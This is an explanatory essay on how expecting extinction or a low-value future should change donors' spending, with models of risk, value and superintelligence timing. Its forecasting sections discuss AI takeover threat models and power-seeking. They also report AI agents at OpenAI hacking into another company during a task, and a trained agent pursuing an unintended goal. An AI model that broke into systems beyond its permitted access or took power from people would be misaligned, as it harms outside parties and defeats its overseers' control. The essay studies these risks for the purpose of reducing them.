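# How expecting early extinction or a low-value future should change philanthropic and research spending

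## The two beliefs and the spending decisions they affect

Existential risk is the risk that humanity will die out or otherwise lose nearly all the value its future could have had. Over the past two decades, philosophers, economists and a small number of large donors have asked how much money should go to reducing such risks rather than to other good causes. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Many also accept longtermism, the view that the best actions now are those with the best effects on the very long-run future. Some of these people expect humanity to die out soon, while others expect it to survive but achieve only a small part of what it could. Either belief is a reason to redirect spending, though the two sometimes favour different causes.

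Take a donor with $10 million, no loyalty to any cause and a wish to do as much good as possible. (The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reason about a similar figure, a philanthropist named Shivani with $10,000 to spend, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*.) The donor has to decide how to divide the money and how fast to spend it. There are five possible uses for it:

- Reducing extinction risk, for instance through defences against engineered pandemics or research on keeping advanced AI systems under control.
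- Improving the futures in which life survives. Among the candidates that MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts forward are work to stop a few people from gathering all power, work to give advanced AI systems good values as well as obedience, and rules for settling space.
- Values research, which is research on what is worth aiming for, roughly ethics.
- Strategy research, which is high-level research on how best to reach a goal already chosen.
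- Helping people and animals alive now, through health programmes in poor countries, say, or better conditions on farms.

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson devised the two research categories with existential risk in mind, but they also apply them to other aims. A donor might decide to minimise the suffering of farm animals, for example, and strategy research would then be the study of how to do so. They also count the charity evaluator GiveWell's choice of priority programmes as strategy research, but place its assessment of single charities at a more specific level, tactics. The donor with the $10 million faces both kinds of question, because the choice between causes depends heavily on values and the choice within a cause depends heavily on strategy. That donor could reasonably spend some of the money on finding out how to spend the rest.

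One grant can serve several of the five uses. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, gives the example of good whistleblower provisions at AI companies, which would help against both extinction and a seizure of power by a few people. Defences against AI-enabled biological weapons are more specialised and mainly help against extinction.

### What each belief claims

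The first belief is that human extinction is more likely than not within a few decades. "Humanity will probably die out soon" is too vague to guide spending because it gives neither a probability nor a date. Someone who gives extinction a 60% chance by 2040 and someone who gives it a 51% chance by 2100 could both agree with it.

The second belief is that, if no existential catastrophe happens this century, the expected value of the future is below 0.5 on MacAskill's scale, where the best feasible future has a value of 1. He defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well one thinks things could go, and calls a future worth at least 0.5 "mostly great". His own estimate of the expected value if we survive is below 0.1, and he puts the chance of survival above 80%.

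MacAskill points out that a future could be wonderful compared with the present and still score low on this scale, because it falls radically short of what was possible. His benchmark is extreme, and a donor who measured the future against the present instead might expect the same events but see no great loss in them.

The two beliefs are independent: neither implies the other, and neither rules the other out. A donor can give survival a 95% chance and expect a surviving civilisation to reach only 5% of the best feasible value. Another can put survival at 30% and expect humanity, if it gets through, to reach 80%. A third can be gloomy on both counts. (Evidence may still link them. MacAskill suspects that a world which only just escapes catastrophe is likely to be badly run in other ways.)

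Someone could also expect a future that is short but good while it lasts. Forethought's *Supplement* to the same series, a more formal version of the argument by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, splits the value of an action into the parts that fall before and after 2100. If people live well until 2070 and then die out, the first part is large and the second is zero. For a longtermist the total is close to zero, because on that view almost all expected value lies in the distant future. A donor who cares mainly about people alive today would value the decades before extinction almost fully, and would have good reason to spend on making them better.

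### Two kinds of extinction, and existential catastrophe

Human extinction means that no humans or descendants of humans remain. Total extinction means that no intelligent life that originated on Earth remains, including AI systems. Total extinction includes human extinction, but humans could go extinct without it, because AI systems might outlive us and build a civilisation, or another species might evolve high intelligence after we are gone.

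Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is a poor definition of the catastrophe people fear. Our species will disappear eventually, so the concern must be with premature extinction. Even then, if our descendants evolved into a different species, that need not be a loss. Nor, from an impartial point of view, need it be a loss if another kind of being replaced us, provided that it was intelligent and sentient, or at least brought about large numbers of lives that went well. She concludes that an extinction catastrophe is best defined as the premature end of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

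Even this leaves out outcomes that could be about as bad. A nuclear war might permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world forever. Writers therefore use the wider term "existential catastrophe" for extinction or any other event that permanently destroys nearly all of the future's value. Nick Bostrom's 2012 definition, reproduced in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, already covered both premature extinction and the drastic, permanent destruction of potential.

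Greaves and Forethought set different thresholds for losing "nearly all" of the future's value. Greaves requires the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, and suggests 90% while allowing that 50% would also be reasonable. Forethought's stricter test requires the future to end up within 0.1 percentage points of zero on a scale where the best feasible future is 100%. Suppose the future's expected value is now 8% on that scale and a permanent dictatorship would cut it to 0.5%. That loss of about 94% passes Greaves's test but fails Forethought's, so under the stricter test the dictatorship counts as survival with very little value.

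Not everyone agrees that extinction would be a great loss. Greaves notes that this judgment follows easily from adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, but much less easily from person-affecting views, which roughly hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. People may also reject it if they give suffering far more weight than happiness, or if they think the harm humans do to other animals outweighs humanity's own welfare. A donor with such views could fully accept the first belief and still have little reason to pay for prevention for the sake of the long-run future.

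### When only the label moves

The difference between human and total extinction matters most for spending on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The standard fear is that misaligned systems will take power from humans. If they do, and then build their own civilisation, total extinction will not have happened, even if no humans survive.

*Announcing*, which introduced a March 2025 debate on an online forum of effective altruists, uses the wide sense. It defines "our" extinction as that of Earth-originating intelligent life, so a world of conscious AI systems living good lives would count as survival even if those systems had killed every human. MacAskill reasons the same way. In a comment on Hutchinson's essay, he gave a chance below 1% that something will happen by 2100 to prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars,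 and a chance above 50% that an event in the same period will meaningfully affect the long-term value of the civilisation that began on Earth. He sees alignment work as mostly about who will guide the future.

Suppose the donor gives $4 million to alignment, $2 million to pandemic defences, $1 million to preventing people who control AI from seizing power, and the other $3 million to research and present needs. If "extinction" means human extinction, the donor will probably report $6 million for reducing extinction risk and $1 million for improving the futures in which life survives. If it means total extinction, the figures for the same grants become $2 million and $5 million.

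Even the first set of figures probably overstates how much of the money goes to preventing extinction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of literal human extinction, given a takeover by misaligned AI, at around 25%, and the expected death toll at about half of all living people. The reasoning is that keeping some humans alive would take a tiny share of such systems' resources, so a slight motive to do so might be enough. These are guesses by one researcher, who describes the notes as low-effort. If they are roughly right, three quarters of the takeovers that the $4 million might avert would not cause human extinction either. A similar doubt applies to the pandemic money. Forethought thinks another species would probably develop a civilisation eventually if only humans died out, though ours is the only lineage known to have done so.

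MacAskill and Trammell say they do not want to win the argument for improving the future by reclassifying work against AI takeover, and they define survival so that a takeover by worthless AI still counts as a failure to survive. The safest course for a donor is to write down which outcome each grant is meant to change: whether intelligent life continues at all, whether humans remain in control, how good the futures under human control are, or how good the futures under AI control are. A commenter on *Announcing* compares takeover to a serious car crash, which people try to avoid both because they might die and because they might survive badly hurt. Money spent on brakes serves both purposes and does not need to be divided between them.

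The donor's values do matter in choosing which outcomes to care about. *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias* (JKM, 2026) argues that longtermists have overemphasised human survival and implicitly given our species a special status that conflicts with their own principle of impartiality. But a donor may have duties to people alive today that do not rest on impartial value. MacAskill accepts that such duties generally favour human survival. For a donor who feels them strongly, human extinction is the right outcome to track, even if a flourishing machine civilisation would follow.

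### Expected value, marginal value and hazard rate

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If survival has a probability of 80%, a surviving future is worth 0.1 on average, and failure is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. None of the possible futures has to have exactly that value. Expected value is useful for comparing actions. For example, a grant that raises it to 0.081 does more than one that raises it to 0.0805.

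Donors decide only where additional money goes, so they need to know marginal value, the good that the next unit of money or labour would do. This can differ greatly from the average. Suppose a programme's first $10 million cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point and its next $10 million will cut it by 0.1 points. The average over the whole $20 million is 0.055 points per million dollars, but a donor who gives after the first $10 million gets only 0.01. A rival programme that offers 0.03 looks worse when compared with that average, but it would reduce risk three times as much with the donor's money. For the same reason, the size of a problem cannot by itself determine how much of a budget it should get.

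The hazard rate is the probability of extinction in a given year, given that it has not happened already. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 10% a year, the chance of surviving seven years is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so the chance of extinction within seven years is about one half. Adding 10% seven times gives 70%, which is too high because each year's risk applies only if extinction has not already happened.

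Assuming a constant hazard is a poor choice for some dangers. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates risks that recur every year, such as an asteroid strike, from risks attached to a single event, such as the creation of a particular technology. Two donors might both put the chance of extinction within seven years at about one half, the first because of a steady 10% risk each year and the second because they expect one dangerous invention in that time. If humanity survives to year eight, the first donor sees the same danger as before, while the second may think that most of the danger has passed. They should therefore plan differently for money they hold until then.

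### High risk, near risk and fixed risk

People who despair of preventing extinction often conflate three claims: that the risk is high, that it is near, and that nobody can change it. These claims don't imply one another. Greaves observes that humanity is certain to end eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, but that end is remote and no one budgets for it. A danger could also be likely and near but still respond to effort, as a fast-moving infection responds to treatment.

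The good a prevention grant does is roughly the amount by which it reduces the probability of extinction, multiplied by the value of what it saves. A high starting risk does not make either factor zero. A near date rules out some grants, since a project that needs ten years is of little use against a danger five years away, but quicker projects can still help. The first factor is zero only if the risk cannot be changed, in which case prevention is pointless however high the risk is and whenever the danger is expected.

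A donor should ask how much their own money could reduce a risk, as well as how much anyone could reduce it. Governments might be able to avert a danger that another $10 million would not reduce, in which case the donor's money is better spent elsewhere even though the danger is preventable. Such judgments have also been unreliable. MacAskill and Trammell report in Forethought's supplement that they were once very sceptical that anyone could reduce the risk of AI takeover. They now think they were wrong, because years of groundwork have produced dozens of organisations worth funding. Those organisations are good evidence that the field can now use more money, but weaker evidence that the risk has fallen, which is the donor's aim.

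Suppose the donor concludes that no spending can change the risk of extinction. If extinction is also certain and close, there is no reason to fund either prevention or improvements to later futures, and the donor can only help those alive now. If the risk is 90%, there is still a 10% chance that life goes on, and money spent on improving that future has a tenth of the expected value it would have if survival were certain.

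The second belief, that the future will have low value, is also different from thinking that no one can raise that value. Hutchinson's hesitation is about whether people can raise it. She finds it very hard to believe that present actions can predictably affect the long term, because their effects tend to fade within years or centuries, though preventing extinction seemed to her a clear exception. She has since come to doubt how far to trust that intuition, given how different the world may be after the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people.

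## Whether a high risk of extinction makes reducing it more valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk of extinction does not always justify more spending on prevention. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably has a short future, and getting it through one century saves only that short future. Thorstad is arguing against people who believe both that the risk is high (his example is 20% a century) and that reducing it does astronomically more good than, say, fighting poverty. He accepts their ethics for the sake of argument, adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live and ranking actions by expected value.

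### The simple model

Thorstad starts from a model that Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed, as Harris notes in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper. It assumes that every century has the same value, *v*, if humanity survives it and no value otherwise, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. This century contributes *v*(1 − *r*) in expectation, the next contributes *v*(1 − *r*)², and so on, for a total of *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The whole future is worth 4*v* if the risk per century is 20%, and 999*v* if it is 0.1%.

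If a grant cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all later ones, or *v*/*r* in total. The grant therefore adds *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. A one-tenth cut adds 0.1*v* whether it lowers the risk from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only *v*.

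If the grant instead cuts the risk by a fixed amount *d*, the gain is *d* × *v*/*r*, which is smaller when the risk is high. A cut of one percentage point adds 0.05*v* if the risk was 20% and 0.5*v* if it was 2%. The right comparison for a given grant depends on how the chance of success varies with the level of risk, but a higher risk doesn't make prevention more valuable under either one.

The result comes from using one number for both present and later risk. Raising that number means that a proportional cut in present risk averts more danger, but also that there is less future to save. The two effects cancel exactly in the simple model, but a donor who expects later risk to differ from present risk has no reason to think they cancel.

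The later risk also includes dangers that the grant does nothing about. In a second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad shows how much this can matter. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological extinction event by 1% of its level. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years at a population of ten billion. On the most favourable of their three models, a year of life cost between $0.125 and $5. Thorstad adds an overall extinction risk of 20% a century and lets the programme reduce biological risk in this century only, and the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. With an overall risk of 1% it is $50 or less. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the same programme loses to them in the first case and beats them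 in the second. (On the two less favourable models it loses in both.)

He makes a similar complaint about Nick Bostrom's well-known 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumes that surviving means lasting another billion years on Earth, with room for 10¹⁶ lives. But for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million, which no grant that works on this century's risk alone can achieve.

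Reducing extinction risk in every century helps less than one might expect. If a grant permanently cut the risk per century, *r*, by a fraction *f*, the gain would be *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. When *r* is 20%, a one-tenth cut is worth about 0.56*v* and a nine-tenths cut is worth 45*v*.

### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries may hold more people, or happier ones, so a constant *v* is probably wrong. Thorstad tries several patterns of growth. Under linear growth the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, under quadratic growth a hundred times and under cubic growth a thousand times. A one-tenth cut in this century's risk then adds:

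| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* | 4.5*v* | 60.5*v* |
| 2% | 0.1*v* | 5*v* | 495*v* | 73,505*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1*v* | 50*v* | 49,950*v* | about 75 million *v* |

Growth makes preventing extinction more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is much larger when the risk is low. Most of the added value lies in later centuries, which a high-risk civilisation probably won't survive to reach.

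These curves start slowly, however, and a sudden jump gives a different answer. Thorstad quotes one estimate from Greaves and MacAskill that the solar system could support about a billion times as many lives per century as Earth. Suppose humanity expanded to that size after 50 centuries and faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century before and after. The chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 70,000, yet cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still gain about 1,400*v*. If the expansion took 100 centuries, it would raise the value of that cut only from 0.1*v* to about 0.12*v*. So a pessimist can consistently think prevention is enormously valuable, but only if they expect a huge expansion fairly soon.

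Thorstad doubts that the population will grow like this. Most demographers expect it to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. These projections assume that present habits will last for many centuries, and Thorstad leaves out digital minds, whose numbers need not depend on how many children people want. Someone who expects digital minds to exist soon and to matter morally can accept these projections and still expect a very large future population.

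If the risk is 20% per century, the sum becomes infinite when value grows exponentially for ever at 25% or more per century, which is only about 0.22% a year. Thorstad replies that no economist expects exponential growth to last indefinitely. At 2.1% a year, income per head would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. This is a good reason to reject the infinite result, but it does not rule out a few centuries of fast growth followed by a high plateau, which would have much the same effect as the sudden jump.

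### The time of perils

Assuming that the danger is temporary helps the pessimist's case most. The time of perils hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. Surviving is worth 1,000*v*, made up of *v* for this century and an expected 999*v* for later ones. The gain is therefore 0.02 × 1,000*v* = 20*v*, which is 200 times the gain in the simple model.

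The gain shrinks quickly if the danger lasts longer or the later risk is higher. With a risk of 20% a century during the perilous period, a one-tenth cut in this century's risk adds:

| Later risk per century | 1 perilous century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
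| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* |

Thorstad compares humanity facing a high risk of extinction to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will last only for the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If it will last a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

When the danger ends with this century, a high risk makes a proportional cut more valuable. If the risk is 0.1% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by one-tenth adds 10*v* when that risk is 10% and 20*v* when it is 20%. A cut of one percentage point adds 10*v* in both cases. If the danger lasts five centuries, the value of cutting this century's risk by one-tenth peaks when the risk is about 20% a century and falls to 3.2*v* at 50%. So the donor most needs a forecast of the risk after the present danger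 has passed.

Thorstad doubts that this later risk will be low enough. Pessimists usually think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be more destructive. They therefore have to explain why humanity will soon learn to control it, and he finds three explanations inadequate.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad objects that they say little about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. For example, greater unity between nations might lead a country with 5% of the world's population to act for everyone. It would then have twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs an effect many times larger.

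Thorstad thinks an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner is one of the best for expecting extinction risk to fall eventually. As a society gets richer, extra consumption adds less to its welfare, while survival becomes worth more because the society has more to lose. A society that used its resources well would move labour and research from consumer goods into safety, and extinction risk would rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Thorstad points out that in this model the risk comes from consumption, whereas the dangers pessimists fear most, such as engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, come from technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. And societies may spend too little on safety, because every country would like others to pay for protection that benefits all.

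Space settlement is the third explanation. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural existential risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk from all sources. A pathogen or an AI system able to kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars as well. Settlements many light-years apart would be safer, but they won't exist for millennia.

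The largest gap in this argument is its treatment of AI. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the other risks, but sets the idea aside as too complicated for one paper. Many people who expect early extinction expect AI to cause it, and they think the danger is confined to the transition to advanced AI. If humanity survives that transition with AI systems it can trust, those systems might also help control pathogens and weapons. This is a reason to take the idea of a short time of perils seriously, though it is hardly proof. A single entity strong enough to keep the risk near zero might also lock in bad values, which would make the long future it protected worth much less.

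The assumption that a 20% risk per century is permanent also needs defending. Our species is about 3,000 centuries old and could not have survived that long at anything near that risk, so anyone who accepts the figure for this century already believes that the risk has risen sharply. Whether it will stay high or fall again is an open question, and neither should be assumed. But its low level before modern technology is weak evidence that it will be low afterwards.

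A donor can act on the time of perils hypothesis without being confident in it. Suppose they give a 10% chance to the version in which the risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance to the simple model. A one-tenth cut then adds 0.1 × 20*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v*, or about 2.1*v*. That is 21 times what the simple model gives, and nearly all of it comes from the hypothesis the donor thinks unlikely. To dismiss prevention on Thorstad's grounds, a donor would have to be close to certain that the danger will last. A 10% chance is not remote, though some people distrust decisions that depend so heavily on an unlikely hypothesis.

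### Which world gets saved

The argument so far assumes that surviving is equally valuable however dangerous the world is. That may be wrong if, as MacAskill suspects, worlds that need saving tend to be badly run. Trammell discussed this in a 2018 post, *Which World Gets Saved*, and Forethought's supplement gives a worked example.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, the risk of existential catastrophe is 2% and Flourishing (the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future) is 19%. In the badly run world, the risk is 38% and Flourishing is 1%. Before learning anything more, a donor should put the risk at 20% and Flourishing at 10%.

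Then the donor learns that their grant prevented a catastrophe. Such a catastrophe was 19 times as likely in the badly run world, so the probability that this is the badly run world rises from 50% to 95%. Expected Flourishing falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Increasing the chance of survival is therefore only about a fifth as valuable as it would seem if the donor multiplied the increase by the original average of 10%.

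The donor should make this correction before giving, since the grant matters only in the worlds where it prevents a catastrophe. The size of the correction depends on the danger. An asteroid is as likely to hit a well-run world as a badly run one, so learning that a grant had stopped an asteroid would be no evidence of how well the world is run, and expected Flourishing would stay at 10%. Nuclear war and careless AI development depend much more on the quality of government, so the correction for them could be large.

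Forethought also gives an opposing argument. Nobody knows how much capability a given amount of computing power can yield. If it can yield a lot, AI will advance faster and a takeover is more likely, but the computing power could also produce more value if things go well. A donor who prevented a takeover would then have some reason to think the future will be better than expected. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument the weaker of the two but call the matter debatable. Their 19-to-1 ratio is an illustration, and nobody has measured how closely risk and bad government are correlated. They add that averting a catastrophe is also evidence that the yearly risk is high and will remain so, which strengthens Thorstad's worry about later centuries.

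### The case from present lives

All of these objections reduce the value of future generations, but preventing extinction may be worth paying for even without counting those generations. Extinction would kill the roughly eight billion people alive today. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would save 160 million lives in expectation, while cutting a 2% risk by a tenth would save 16 million. For present lives alone, a higher risk does make a proportional cut more valuable, however long humanity would otherwise have lasted.

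Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this reasoning to public spending in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, and Forethought gives a short version of the calculation. US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At that rate, each American would pay about $10,000 to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. That comes to about $3.4 trillion for some 340 million people (Forethought says "over $1 trillion"). Forethought doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but the calculation shows that a government could justify a large programme by its own citizens' interests alone.

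Preventing extinction has to be much more cost-effective to justify a donor's money than a government's, because a donor can save lives cheaply elsewhere. GiveWell estimated in 2021 that bed nets save a life for about $5,000, so the donor with $10 million could save about 2,000 people from malaria. To save as many in expectation by preventing extinction, the same money would have to cut the risk by 2,000 in eight billion, or one in four million. Counting years of life instead would raise that threshold a little, because malaria mostly kills young children, who have more years to lose than the average person. A good research group might well achieve a larger cut than one in four million, but it might also achieve nothing, and nobody can measure changes of that size. Still, the calculation shows that a donor need not expect a long future to prefer prevention. Thorstad agrees that some efforts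 may be cheap enough to justify on these grounds and says that his models do little to challenge them.

High background risk still matters here, though less than it does for the long-run future. Someone with 40 years left would lose all of them in an extinction this year. But if the hazard rate of extinction stayed at 10% a year, saving that person once would give them only about eight more years on average, so it would be worth a fifth as much.

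### If only existing people count

Some donors go further and give no weight to people who don't yet exist. For them, AI raises a difficulty that pandemics don't, because it might kill everyone but might also greatly extend their lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets aside future generations and asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be best for those alive today.

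His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be about 33%.

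Launching later gives researchers time to make the systems safer, but people die in the meantime. If the risk falls by 10% of its level each year, the best plan under Bostrom's formula is to wait until it has dropped to about 19% and then launch. That takes about eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and about nine years from 50%. If the risk falls by only 1% of its level each year, it is best to launch immediately from a starting risk of 20%, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Discounting later years of life, or assuming that each extra year is worth less than the one before, makes the best launch date later, while expecting life to be much better after a successful launch makes it earlier. In many of his more detailed versions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can test the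 actual system.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious result. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay heavily to avoid extinction by AI, even if the risk were low. If the risk cannot be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI at all. The disagreement is largely about how much good an excellent outcome can do. Growiec and Prettner's planner is averse to risk, and the case for caution fails only if welfare at any one time can rise without limit as people get richer. Most of Bostrom's gain comes from extra years of life. A donor who thinks a 1,400-year life would be worth far less than 35 times a 40-year life should accept much less risk than Bostrom does.

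Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and he lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming permanent. But his figures can help donors distinguish between two kinds of grant that are often grouped together as AI safety. If success would bring 1,400 years of life, research that cuts the risk by one percentage point without delaying the launch is worth 14 expected years to every living person, compared with 0.4 years if they stood to lose only an ordinary 40. A campaign for delay is harder to justify, because when the risk is 20%, another year of waiting benefits existing people only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. A donor who counts future generations can accept a much smaller reduction in risk per year of delay, and Bostrom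 argued in 2003 that on such a view even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

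## Which forecast to plan for when extinction may be near

Forecasts of extinction differ widely, and so do the events they describe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was giving a personal view and said the risk from today's models is low, according to the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, then told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

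Others are much less or much more worried. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, think everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, though MIRI (2025) adds that people can still prevent its creation.

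Most of these estimates are too low to support the first belief, that extinction is more likely than not within a few decades. A risk of 10% per decade would add up to only about 27% over three decades. Dalrymple's old estimate was close to one half, but his new one is at least five times lower, so a donor who had committed everything based on the old figure would now have the wrong plan.

Forecasts of AI capability do not estimate the probability of extinction. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most tasks) was nine years away and the mean was 14.6. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

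Extinction requires more than the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 70% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years and a 30% chance that humans lose control of it if it does. If Redwood Research's guess is right that a takeover would cause human extinction a quarter of the time, the chance of extinction by this route is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.25, or about 5%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. That risk covers only the first two steps, the arrival of superintelligence and the loss of control, and not whether extinction follows.

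Surveys often ask about events milder than extinction. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that 272 experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, defined as mass casualties or losses above $100 billion. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) describes another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems, but someone could want that while putting the chance of extinction at 2%.

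### A sceptic's objection

Most forecasts of extinction by AI assume that advanced systems will seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has shown they would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with different goals will all seek it. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A forecaster therefore has to show that AI systems would care so little about anything else that they would permanently disempower humanity.

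Defenders of the usual reasoning point out that training often produces goals the designers did not intend. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts such cases but notes that many involve very simple systems, and that a slightly wrong goal need not lead to a takeover. Language models also encode a great deal of information about human morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, its answer was no, and it gave the right moral reasons. He also finds the mathematical theorems about power-seeking inadequate. The best known shows that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping options open, which is a much weaker result than showing that they favour world domination.

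The tumour question is weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer in conversation and still behave badly during a long task. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company while trying to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A break-in is far from a takeover, so the incident does not supply the missing step either. Thorstad's objection is a reason to lower the 30% in the calculation above, but not to set it to zero, because a poor argument for a danger is not evidence of safety.

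### Why near-certain doom weakens prevention

If a donor accepts the most pessimistic forecasts, whether prevention deserves the most money depends on how effort changes the chance of survival. The previous section considered grants that cut the risk by a fixed proportion, but such an effect is hard to believe when the risk is very high. Cutting a 95% risk by a tenth would raise the chance of survival from 5% to 14.5%, nearly tripling it.

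A more cautious assumption is that a given effort multiplies the odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, and multiplying the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to it. For a small addition, the resulting change in *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 5%, so the same push is worth about five times as much at 50%. An effort that raises the odds by a tenth has these effects:

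| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 5.47% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 21.57% | 1.57 |
| 50% | 52.38% | 2.38 |
| 80% | 81.48% | 1.48 |
| 95% | 95.43% | 0.43 |

Under the log-odds rule, prevention adds as little to the chance of survival when survival is nearly certain as when extinction is. At low risk, the rule gives almost the same results as a proportional cut in risk. The two rules diverge only when survival is unlikely.

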